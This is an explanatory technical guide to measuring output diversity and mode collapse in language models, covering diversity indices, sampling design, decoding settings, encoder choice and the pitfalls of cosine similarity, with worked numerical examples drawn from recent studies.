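# Measuring output diversity and mode collapse in language models with embedding-space statistics

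## What output diversity and mode collapse mean, and what embeddings can show

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a different answer each time. Output diversity is how much those answers differ in a respect that the measurer must specify, such as meaning or style. A common way to measure it is to generate many answers to one prompt, use a second model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, and summarise how widely the lists are spread.

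"Write a metaphor about time" has become the standard example. The prompt has no right answer, and a person might compare time to a train or a candle. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave it to 25 models, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, ran nearly the same test on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and used a language model to identify the metaphors in each of the 750 answers. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Rarer choices included a glacier and a shadow. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.) Neither team disputes that the river dominates, but they disagree about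 whether "two clusters" describes such results fairly.

A base model is a language model that has learned only to continue text, with no further training as an assistant. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked one to complete a sentence beginning "time is", and its comparisons ranged from a rubber band to a worm. The variety shrank when they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same sentence. With that prefix, 87% of the completions from Llama 3.1 8B, a base model from Meta, described time as a river, and 85% of those from another base model, OLMo 3 7B, described it as a thief. The completions still differed from one another. For example, the river might carry us along in one and never flow backwards in another. Whether such completions count as diverse depends on which kind of difference one has chosen to measure.

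### Mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few kinds of answer although many would be acceptable. A model that always answers "56" when asked for seven times eight has not collapsed, because only one answer is correct.

The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, and a collection of photographs has many modes, one for each common kind of picture. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes mode collapse as the failure in which the generator maps many different random inputs to the same output. Complete collapse was rare in practice, but partial collapse was common, with a generator producing many images with the same colours or textures,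 or several views of the same dog.

The pseudonymous researcher janus applied the term to assistants in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post comparing OpenAI's base model davinci with a tuned model, text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model gave almost the same reply every time, to the effect that there is no one answer. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bump at 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. janus first attributed the narrowing to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but retracted this after OpenAI disclosed that it had tuned the model by a supervised method, as *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* records. The observations stood, but the episode is an early warning against inferring the cause of narrowed outputs from the outputs alone.

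### The stages of training

Since much of the argument about collapse concerns which stage of training produces it, the stages need names. Pretraining comes first: the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and the result is the base model. Everything afterwards is post-training, which usually runs in this order:

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model trains on examples of instructions paired with good answers, and so learns to respond to a request instead of merely continuing it.
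2. Preference tuning. The model trains on judgements that one answer is better than another. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the ranked pairs directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the judgements and then trains the language model to score well on it.
3. Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. A program verifies the output, for example by comparing a final number or running a piece of code, and the model gets a reward when the check succeeds.

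Developers vary the stages of post-training. For example, one line of the Olmo 3 family of open models goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied this family in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* because its developers released a checkpoint after every stage. Models that go through all the stages generally produce less varied outputs than the base model they came from.

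### Why anyone measures it

The most practical reason to care about output diversity is repeated sampling. One way to get better results from a model on a hard problem is to draw many solutions and take the most frequent answer, or keep any that passes a test. This works only if the attempts differ, because repeating the same mistake doesn't produce a correct answer. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models overtook models trained with checkable rewards once the number of samples was large.

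In creative work, low output diversity harms users as a group. Each person who asks for a slogan may get a good one and have no way of knowing that thousands of others got nearly the same one. Such requests are common. Jiang and colleagues sorted some 26,000 open-ended queries from real conversations with chatbots and found that 58% asked for creative content and 15% for ideas. They worry that people who repeatedly see the same few ideas will come to think more alike. On contested moral or political questions, the concern is that one viewpoint will crowd out the others because the same model answers everyone.

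A model with narrow output can also pass that narrowness on to later models through training data. Developers increasingly train models on text that earlier models wrote, and Fortier and colleagues point to research in which models trained repeatedly on such text lost the rare parts of the original distribution first.

A diversity score has to be read alongside some measure of quality, because more diversity is not always better. Random strings of characters, for example, would be extremely diverse. In the tests by Karouzos and colleagues, a language model acting as judge chose the tuned models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, even though the tuned models' stories were much more alike.

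### Different in what respect?

Lexical diversity is variety in word choice, and semantic diversity is variety in meaning. Stylistic diversity is variety in register and manner. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, chose not to score it separately because it is hard to pin down and shows up partly in vocabulary and grammar. Logical diversity concerns whether the texts make claims that could all be true together. Researchers estimate it with a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

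Lexical and semantic diversity were almost uncorrelated (−0.14) across the models and tasks that Guo and colleagues tested. They can even move in opposite directions within a single model family. On a set of story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in a tuned one, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, meaning the tuned model's stories were more alike but used more varied words. Logical diversity can also differ from semantic diversity. On prompts about contested values, one tuned model's answers became more similar in phrasing but contradicted one another more often than they agreed. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected a real plurality of positions or incoherence.

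The older diversity statistics count overlapping words, so they measure only the first of these. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts by the total number of such sequences. Self-BLEU scores each text by how many of its word sequences also occur in the others, so a high value means repetition. Distinct-2 can wrongly score two texts that share a meaning as more diverse than two that differ in meaning. "Time is a river that carries everything away" and "Hours flow like a stream, sweeping all things along" express the same idea, but their fifteen two-word sequences are all different, so distinct-2 is 1, the maximum. "Time is a thief" and "Time is a gift" mean nearly opposite things, but only four of their six two-word sequences are different, so distinct-2 is 0.67.

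Word counts can still be useful. Fortier and colleagues found that, across 100 open-ended prompts, repetition of single words tracked similarity of meaning fairly well, with median correlations between 0.71 and 0.78 depending on the model. Distinct-2 and Self-BLEU, which rely on exact phrase matches, tracked it less well.

### Turning meaning into geometry

An encoder, also called an embedding model, turns a text into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) called the text's embedding. Two encoders that recur in this research are OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which by default gives 1,536 numbers per text, and the freely available all-mpnet-base-v2, which gives 768.

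Training makes the numbers in an embedding meaningful. Developers typically start with a network already trained on language and collect many pairs of texts that belong together, such as a sentence and its paraphrase or a question and its answer. The network computes a vector for each text. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that the vectors of matching texts point in more similar directions and those of mismatched texts point further apart. After millions of these adjustments, sentences that use "river" and sentences that use "stream" tend to have similar vectors even if they share no phrases. Which texts end up close together depends on how the pairs were matched. Matching them by style instead of content produces an encoder of style. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats embedding statistics as general tools that can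 measure any kind of diversity for which there is a suitable encoder.

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors a and b of three numbers each:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a = (2, 1, 0) and b = (1, 2, 0), the numerator is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 and both lengths are √5, so the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. A third vector, c = (0, 0, 3), is perpendicular to both, so its cosine with each is 0. Doubling a to (4, 2, 0) does not change these cosines, because cosine depends only on direction. Two vectors with the same direction have a cosine of 1.

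The cosine between two embeddings depends on everything the encoder captures, not just on whether the texts share an idea. Fortier and colleagues looked at completions that shared the most common comparison for a topic. Llama's "time is a river" completions had an average cosine of 0.69 with one another, while its "nostalgia is a time machine" completions averaged 0.91. All the completions within each group made the same comparison, so the difference must come from the rest of the sentence.

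### Variety, balance and disparity

Even after we decide in what respect outputs should differ, "more diverse" can mean several things. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, found three properties behind the word's use in fields from ecology to energy policy. Variety is how many categories a set contains, balance is how evenly the set fills them, and disparity is how different the categories are from each other. Each property is necessary for diversity but not sufficient by itself. For example, a community of twenty beetle species is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Stirling also doubted that any single index could combine the three properties in a uniquely correct way, so every diversity score depends on someone's decision about how to weight them.

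Ecologists have a convenient unit for such scores. The effective number of a set is the number of equally common, wholly different items that would be as diverse as the set itself. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, gives the example of the great apes: there are eight species, but 99.99% of the animals are human, so there is effectively one. The standard version, as van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, sets it out, is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, where pᵢ is the share of category i:

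effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

With two categories at 0.5 each, the entropy is ln 2 = 0.693 and the effective number is exactly 2. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.325 and the effective number to 1.38, which is closer to one category than two even though both are still present. Taking the exponential gives sensible proportions. Sixteen equally common categories have twice the effective number of eight, but their entropy is only a third higher. For this reason, the ecologist Lou Jost argued in 2006 that effective numbers, not raw entropies, should be called diversity.

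The formula belongs to a family called Hill numbers, after M. O. Hill, who described it in 1973. The family has a parameter q, and a higher q gives more weight to common categories. For the 0.9 and 0.1 split, q = 0 counts the categories and gives 2, q = 1 is the entropy version and gives 1.38, and q = 2 gives 1.22. Leinster doesn't regard any single value of q as the right one. A low q is useful for checking whether rare answers ever turn up, and a higher q for describing what most users see.

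Ten imaginary answers to the time prompt show what the entropy version registers when one property changes at a time.

| Ten answers | Property changed from the first row | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 river, 5 thief | none | 2.00 |
| 2 each of river, thief, weaver, candle, train | variety | 5.00 |
| 9 river, 1 thief | balance | 1.38 |
| 5 river, 5 stream | disparity | 2.00 |

Schaeffer and colleagues obtained an effective number of 6.23 on the real answers when they counted every metaphor that appeared. Much of that came from a few models that tended to list several metaphors in one answer. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86. A value near two could mean two equally popular metaphors or one dominant metaphor and a scattering of others, and only the shares can show which. Here the river dominated, with 85.1%.

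The last row of the table shows a problem that better labelling cannot fix. A river and a stream are almost the same metaphor, but the formula counts them as entirely different because it uses only each category's share. Leinster's solution is to include the similarities between categories in the calculation as well. Embeddings provide a similarity for any pair of texts, so nobody has to define the categories first. The Vendi score uses these similarities, measured as cosines between the outputs' embeddings, to compute an effective number.

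## Designing the sample: prompts, generations and decoding settings

A diversity score describes a set of answers, so it depends on how the evaluator generates them. Some choices, such as the prompt format, can change the score as much as switching models does.

### Choosing prompts

Prompts for testing mode collapse need many acceptable answers, because a low diversity score on a question with one right answer doesn't indicate a flaw in the model. A maths problem can still qualify if the evaluator compares solution methods and ignores the final number, which should be the same every time.

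Scores vary widely even among open-ended prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for metaphors about twelve topics. The average cosine similarity between answers from the same model was 0.854 for time, the highest of the twelve, and 0.741 for food. Using only the time prompt would have made the models look more repetitive than they are on most topics. The team fixed its topics before collecting any answers, so it could not pick them to suit a conclusion. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) reports scores separately for eight task categories. At temperature 1.0, GPT-4o's embedding diversity ranged from 0.03 in some categories to 0.07 in another.

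The wording of the prompt also affects measured diversity. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the spread of the pooled embeddings rose by 30%. Among the answers that a language model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to 34%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance.

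### Within a prompt, across prompts and across models

Researchers can collect many answers to one prompt or one answer to each of many prompts. Guo and colleagues collected one answer to each of 10,000 inputs per task to measure how rich a model's language is across a large body of text. That design cannot detect collapse on a single prompt. A model that always gave the same answer to a given question could still score well because the questions differ.

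A similar ambiguity arises when a study pools several models. Schaeffer and colleagues explain it with two forests that contain the same fifty tree species. In one, every small plot has all fifty. In the other, each plot has a single species, but the species differs between plots. Ecologists call diversity within a plot alpha, between plots beta, and across the whole forest gamma. For language models, these correspond to diversity within a model, between models, and across the pooled models.

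Mean squared distance splits exactly into these parts. First scale every embedding to length one. Then:

- alpha is the mean squared distance of each answer from its own model's average, averaged over the models
- beta is the mean squared distance of the models' averages from the overall average
- gamma is the mean squared distance of all the answers from the overall average

If every model contributes the same number of answers, gamma = alpha + beta.

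Suppose two models give two answers each, and each answer is embedded as two numbers. Model A's answers are (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28). Their average is (0.96, 0), and each lies a squared distance of 0.28² = 0.078 from it. Model B's answers are (0.28, 0.96) and (−0.28, 0.96), which have the same spread around (0, 0.96), so alpha is 0.078. Each model's average lies a squared distance of 0.48² + 0.48² = 0.461 from the overall average, (0.48, 0.48), so beta is 0.461 and gamma is 0.539. The second row of the table shows the same four answers divided differently between the models.

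| Model A | Model B | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 0.28), (0.96, −0.28) | (0.28, 0.96), (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.078 | 0.461 | 0.539 |
| (0.96, 0.28), (−0.28, 0.96) | (0.96, −0.28), (0.28, 0.96) | 0.500 | 0.039 | 0.539 |

Both rows have the same pooled diversity, but in the first row each model's outputs are nearly identical to one another. Someone who uses only one of those models would see almost none of the pooled variety, and could see more by switching between models. In the second row, switching would add very little.

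Across the fifteen models and twelve topics in Schaeffer and colleagues' data, diversity within models (alpha) averaged 0.191 and total diversity (gamma) averaged 0.341, which leaves 0.150 for diversity between models (beta). Their charts show 0.184 for beta because Schaeffer and colleagues rescaled each model's average embedding to length one, so alpha and beta no longer add up to gamma. The same calculation with prompts in place of models separates variety within each prompt from variety that exists only because the prompts differ.

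### How many answers per prompt

Studies differ widely in how many answers they collect. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) took ten answers to each of 512 prompts per dataset for most tasks, while Schaeffer and colleagues took fifty from each model. The right number depends partly on how rare an answer one hopes to see. If a model gives some answer 2% of the time, the probability of missing it is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, with ten samples and about 36% with fifty. Small sets have the advantage that people can check them. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which human judges struggled to rate the diversity of sets larger than ten.

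Average distances between answers are not always comparable across sets of different sizes. If the average covers only pairs of two separate answers, its expected value is the same at any set size. Some formulas also pair each answer with itself, at distance zero, which multiplies the average by (n − 1)/n for a set of n answers. With a true average distance of 0.20, such a formula gives 0.16 on average for five answers and 0.196 for fifty.

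Counts of distinct answers or clusters depend much more on sample size. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a clustering model to 2,150 time metaphors from 43 models and got 42 clusters. Subsets of 750 answers from 15 of those models gave only 16 to 18. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4o with 10 samples per step and then 20. In both cases, the number of distinct meanings was most often near the maximum possible, which suggests that the sample size limited the count more than the model did. The Vendi score also depends on sample size.

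The remedy for unequal set sizes is to cut every set to the size of the smallest. Averaging scores over many random subsets of that size reduces the noise that a single draw would add. Model rankings may depend less on set size than the scores do. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), answer diversity on one set of open-ended prompts kept growing as more answers were sampled, but the order of the models hardly changed.

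### The prompt as the unit of analysis

Fifty answers to one prompt form 1,225 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each answer appears in 49 of them and all the answers come from the same prompt. Generating more answers improves the estimate for that prompt but does not show how the model behaves on other prompts.

The usual solution is to compute one score per prompt, average the scores, and estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap over prompts. With 100 prompts, one draws 100 at random with replacement and averages their scores. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages forms a 95% confidence interval. To compare two models, one resamples the per-prompt differences between their scores, which removes the variation caused by some prompts drawing more varied responses than others. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used this paired version to compare sampling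 methods in *One Model, Many Modes*.

Schaeffer and colleagues had 108 combinations of topic, scale and metric for each rewording of their prompt. Because these combinations reused the same twelve topics, the team ran its significance tests over the topics. With twelve topics, a one-sided sign test (which counts how many topics moved in the predicted direction) can't give a p-value below 1/4,096, even if all twelve agree. Claims about language models in general also need to allow for the choice of models, and the same team recalculated its results with each model left out in turn.

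### Temperature and top-p

A language model gives each possible next token a raw score. The software divides these scores by the temperature, then converts them into probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1 have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at temperature 2, and 0.988 and 0.012 at temperature 0.5. With top-p sampling, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p, and samples only from those.

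With temperature and top-p both set to 1, samples come from the model's unaltered distribution. This is the natural choice for a claim about what training did to a model, and Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) used it as their default in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. A claim about what users see calls for each model's recommended settings. Using the same settings for every model is sometimes impractical. Anthropic advises against setting temperature and top-p together, so Schaeffer and colleagues set only the temperature for the six Anthropic models and used a top-p of 0.9 for the other nine.

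The effect of temperature depends on how a model was trained. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, generated stories with three post-training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B at twenty combinations of temperature and top-p. A separate model then judged which of two stories was closer in plot to a third. When one of the two came from the same checkpoint as the third, the judge picked it 99.2% of the time for the SFT checkpoint at temperature 0.2, but 76.9% of the time at temperature 1.0. Temperature had little effect on the later checkpoints, taken after DPO and after reinforcement learning, and top-p had no consistent effect on any of the three. The measured loss of diversity from preference tuning therefore depends on the sampling temperature.

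The effect of temperature also depends on what one measures. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic effect on style. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a higher temperature slightly increased the variety of names, style and tone in stories from a model trained for diversity, but hardly changed the variety of genres. The version without that training was less diverse at temperature 1.2 than the trained one at 0.8.

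At very high temperatures, diversity scores can rise because the text becomes incoherent. *p-less Sampling* (2025) reports the diversity of answers on a question-answering test at five temperatures. With top-p sampling, diversity stayed at about 0.63 for the first three temperatures, then jumped to 0.73 and 1.00. Such jumps came with worse reasoning. A higher temperature doesn't always raise the score, however. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), which studied several models interacting, semantic diversity within a run generally peaked at intermediate temperatures, and some text at temperature 2 was fragmented. It is sensible to measure at several temperatures and plot diversity against quality.

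### Base models and chat templates

A base model may not follow an instruction, so comparing it with a tuned model requires a way to get it to do the task. One way is prefilling, in which the researcher writes the start of the answer. Springer and colleagues asked tuned models for a story beginning "Once upon a time" and had base models continue from those words. Researchers can also use a few-shot prompt, which first shows the model several examples of the task, but the base model may borrow the examples' subjects or style. D K and Hatzel left the base model out because its stories were incoherent and overran the word limit.

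Prefilling can itself change diversity, as it did when Fortier and colleagues gave base models a cheerful prefix. The fairest design gives both models the same opening words and excludes those words from the encoded text.

Chat templates can make a tuned model's output less diverse. Chat software normally wraps the user's request in a template, with special tokens that mark who is speaking. Yun and colleagues compared this full template with the bare instruction for five tuned models on nine tasks. Diversity was higher without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one story-completion task, removing the template doubled Llama 3 8B's mean pairwise distance from 0.19 to 0.38. Plain-text speaker labels without special tokens also reduced diversity. Raising the temperature increased diversity less with the template than without it. When the prompt kept the template and added a request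 for creativity, diversity on most tasks stayed below the level with the bare instruction.

A version of Llama 3.2 3B that Yun and colleagues fine-tuned with the template solved 39% of school maths problems when prompted with the template and 24% when given the bare instruction. Some of the extra spread without the template may therefore come from off-task answers, which embedding distance alone would count as diversity. Comparing a base model without a template to a tuned model with one mixes the effect of training with that of format. Testing the tuned model with and without the template separates the two effects.

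### Several answers in one context

One can ask a model for ten answers in a single reply, or keep asking for another in the same conversation, instead of sampling answers independently. Earlier answers are then in the context, so the model can avoid repeating them. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) found that both approaches gave more diversity than independent sampling at similar quality and the same budget. In Chen and colleagues' study, a language model rated diversity on a five-point scale at 1.92 for independent samples and 2.81 for repeated requests in one conversation, but quality fell from 3.72 to 3.00.

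Asking for several answers in one context measures how many different answers a model can produce on request. Independent samples measure what separate users would get, so they are the right way to test whether everyone receives the same answer. Springer and colleagues tested both and found that asking for up to 32 stories in one context increased diversity, but not to the base model's level. This rules out the explanation that the tuned models seemed less diverse only because the prompt didn't ask for variety. Answers from one context are not independent, so the bootstrap should resample whole contexts rather than individual answers.

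### Cleaning the answers

Cleaning rules need fixing before anyone sees the scores, and they should be the same for every model.

Many models write a reasoning trace before they answer. Unless the study is about reasoning traces, only the final answer should go to the encoder. Springer and colleagues trained models that wrote descriptive tags before each story, and they removed the tags before scoring.

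A few refusals can make a repetitive model look varied. If 50 answers have an average distance of 0.20 from one another, replacing five with refusals that are 0.80 from the real answers and 0.10 from each other raises the average to 0.31. If nearly all the answers are refusals, the average falls. The refusal rate belongs in the results as a separate number, and diversity should be computed over the remaining answers.

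**Boilerplate and lists.** An opening such as "Here is a metaphor about time:" makes answers more alike, so it should be removed if the study concerns meaning and kept if it concerns style. Answers that list several options are a bigger problem. In Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of the 2,150 time metaphors, one model that answered with brainstorming lists supplied 37% of all the metaphors. Removing its 50 answers reduced the effective number from 7.11 to 2.05.

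Exact duplicates should normally stay in the sample, because the study measures repetition. If nine answers are "Time is a river" and one is "Time is a thief", the effective number is 1.38. Removing duplicates would raise it to 2. A duplicate should be removed only if the software created it, for example by returning a stored reply instead of generating a new one.

Degenerate text, such as gibberish, endless loops and answers to some other question, inflates many diversity scores. A minimum quality threshold can exclude it, but may remove far more outputs from a base model than from a tuned one, leaving a sample that represents only part of what the base model writes. Reporting the score before and after filtering shows how much the filter changes it. After filtering, the sets will need to be cut to equal size again.

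### What to report

- the exact prompts, how the researchers chose them, and whether they have one right answer or many
- the number of prompts, models and answers per prompt, with the size of any subsamples
- whether the score is within-prompt, across-prompt, within-model, between-model or pooled
- the model versions and the dates of sampling
- temperature, top-p and maximum length for each model, and whether these are matched or recommended settings
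- the chat template, system prompt, prefilled words and few-shot examples
- whether the answers are independent or share a context
- every cleaning rule, with the number of answers it removed from each model
- a measure of quality for the same answers
- the confidence interval and the unit of resampling
- the median length of the answers, since length affects embeddings too

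## Choosing an encoder and testing it

After cleaning the answers, the evaluator chooses an encoder to turn them into vectors. The encoder determines which differences between answers can affect the score. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With all-mpnet-base-v2, which encodes meaning, the mean pairwise distance (one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs) was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the machine essays. With an encoder of writing style, the distances were 0.348 and 0.089. The machine essays were about as varied in content but far more uniform in style, and an evaluator who used only the first encoder would have reported no difference.

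### What training pulls together

Training on matched pairs usually minimises a contrastive loss. For a text q, its partner d⁺ and many mismatched texts, the common version, InfoNCE, which *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) describes, is:

loss = −ln [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d)/τ) ]

Here s is the similarity between two embeddings, usually the cosine, and the sum runs over all the candidates, including the true partner. The constant τ is called a temperature, but it is unrelated to the temperature used for sampling answers. The loss is near zero when the true partner is much more similar to q than any other candidate in the batch.

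Some encoders for search use the dot product for s, which is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors. In these encoders, vector length carries information that the cosine discards. An evaluator should compare embeddings with the function the developers used in training, which is normally listed in the model's documentation.

The formula leaves open which texts count as partners, and each choice has predictable side effects.

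| Training pairs | Texts that end up close | Likely problem when measuring diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity: paraphrases, sentences that people rated alike | Texts with similar content | A shared subject can outweigh opposite claims about it |
| Retrieval: a question and a passage that answers it | Texts relevant to the same query | All the answers to one prompt are relevant to it, so they may look alike |
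| Style: texts by the same author | Texts in a similar manner | New ideas in the same voice hardly register |
| Code: a description and a program that fits it | Programs with the same purpose | Two different algorithms for one task may look alike |

A specialised encoder may not capture the intended difference. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that code encoders were no better than general ones at distinguishing approaches to maths problems.

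### Pooling and input length

An encoder computes one vector per token, then a pooling rule combines them into one vector per text. Some encoders average the token vectors, which is called mean pooling, while others keep only the vector of a special first token or of the last token. The evaluator should use the rule the encoder was trained with. If software silently substitutes another rule, it returns vectors the encoder was not trained to produce.

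Every encoder also has a maximum input length, and most software drops any text beyond it without warning. The version of all-mpnet-base-v2 that Chen and colleagues used has a limit of 384 tokens, or about 290 English words. BGE-M3, a multilingual retrieval encoder, accepts up to 8,192 tokens. For 1,000-word stories, the shorter limit means the score measures only how varied the openings are. Two stories with similar openings but different endings would count as near-duplicates.

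Instead of using an encoder with a longer input limit, one can cut each text into chunks, embed them separately and pool the results, as the emb-diversity software does. Averaging over many chunks can blur what is distinctive about a text, so all the texts in a comparison need the same treatment. Before addressing the limit, it helps to count how many answers exceed it. Chen and colleagues found that diversity scores from BGE-M3 and all-mpnet-base-v2 had a rank correlation of 0.98 on ten-answer sets from four creative and mathematical tasks, although the encoders' maximum input lengths differ twentyfold.

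### Anisotropy and the random-pair check

In many encoders, two unrelated texts have a cosine well above zero because the embeddings crowd around a few directions. This is called anisotropy. Suppose that the first number in each embedding is the same for every text and the other two encode meaning. Two texts with unrelated meanings might have the embeddings (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Their meaning parts are perpendicular, but the cosine of the whole vectors is 9/10 = 0.9. A perfect paraphrase of the first text would score 1, so the range from unrelated to identical runs only from 0.9 to 1. A mean pairwise cosine distance of 0.08 would then look like severe collapse, even though the texts have almost nothing in common.

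The random-pair check shows where an encoder's scale begins:

1. Take a few hundred pairs of texts that should be unrelated, such as answers to different prompts. They should resemble the study's answers in length and format.
2. Compute the average cosine over these pairs.
3. Do the same for pairs of paraphrases.

Differences in meaning show up in the range between the average similarity of unrelated texts and that of paraphrases. If unrelated texts average 0.90 and paraphrases 0.98, a model whose answers average 0.92 is much closer to the unrelated average. If the encoder instead gave unrelated texts an average of 0.02, the same 0.92 would indicate very repetitive answers.

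The averages vary widely between encoders. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured them for nineteen encoders on sentences from seven datasets. GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which were not trained for similarity, had averages of 0.996 and 0.954. Among encoders with contrastive training, E5-large had 0.696, BGE-large 0.308 and all-mpnet-base-v2 0.016. The averages also depend on the texts. On Reddit comments, Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, got 0.924 for DeBERTa, 0.520 for BGE-base and 0.111 for all-mpnet-base-v2. The last two are well above Parupudi's values for the same encoder families. It is therefore necessary to run the check on one's own texts, even when a published figure is available.

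### When cosine is the right comparison

A high random-pair average makes scores hard to read, but it does not always make them wrong. In the example above, the first number was constant, so it compressed the cosines without changing their order. The order can become wrong when the dominant number varies between texts for reasons unrelated to meaning. Suppose it is 3 in two texts with related meanings, (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0.6, 0.8), and 6 in two unrelated texts, (6, 1, 0) and (6, 0, 1). The related pair has a cosine of 0.96, but the unrelated pair scores higher, at 36/37 = 0.973.

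Parupudi tested when this happens in practice by scoring sentence pairs with nineteen similarity formulas on each of the nineteen encoders and checking the results against labels for similarity, paraphrase and entailment. The formulas included cosine, Euclidean distance, Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors' entries) and a rank measure that compares only the order of the entries. Parupudi also computed the share of each encoder's total variance that falls in its most variable coordinate. In GPT-2, one of the 768 coordinates held 41% of the variance. The share was above 1% in nine encoders and below 1% in the other ten.

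| | Nine encoders above 1% | Ten encoders below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of cosine with the labels | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Average gain from the best alternative formula | 0.055 | 0.001 |
| Change in cosine's correlation after removing the ten strongest directions | +0.093 | −0.014 |

Cosine works as well as any of the alternatives on encoders that spread their variance evenly. On encoders that concentrate it in a few directions, rank-based formulas and measures related to Manhattan distance do better because a single very large coordinate cannot dominate the result. Removing the ten strongest directions from these encoders eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage, while removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. This is good evidence that the dominant directions cause cosine's weaker performance, though Parupudi notes that removing them also removes whatever else they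 encode.

The table also suggests that most diversity studies would do better to change the encoder than the formula. Even with the best alternative formula, the crowded encoders averaged about 0.38, far below the other encoders with plain cosine.

The random-pair average only roughly indicates which group an encoder belongs to. E5-large has a high average, 0.696, but only 0.2% of its variance lies in one coordinate, and cosine works well on it. E5-Mistral has a lower average, 0.406, but falls in the crowded group despite its contrastive training. Both numbers take little compute, so an evaluator can report the average to help readers interpret the scale and the variance share to show whether cosine is safe. Parupudi's texts were short and mostly English, and the labels were for pairs of sentences, not the spread of whole sets.

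### Are cosine values arbitrary?

A more basic objection is that a cosine between learned embeddings may reflect an accident of training. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for a simple kind of recommender system. The system gives each user and each item a vector, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Multiplying every item's first coordinate by 3 and dividing every user's first coordinate by 3 leaves every prediction the same.

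For example, take the items (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the user (2, 4). The dot products are 6 and −2, and the cosine between the items is 0. After the rescaling, the items are (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user is (2/3, 4). The dot products are unchanged, but the cosine between the items is now 0.8. Because the dot products are the same, we can't use the data to choose between the two cosines. In one extreme case, Steck and colleagues chose a rescaling that made the cosine between every pair of different items exactly zero.

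Whether this happens depends on how the developers penalise large values during training. Steck and colleagues analysed two penalties, one that leaves the rescaling free and one that fixes it. Their proof covers only linear models. They expected deep networks to have similar or worse problems but did not demonstrate it.

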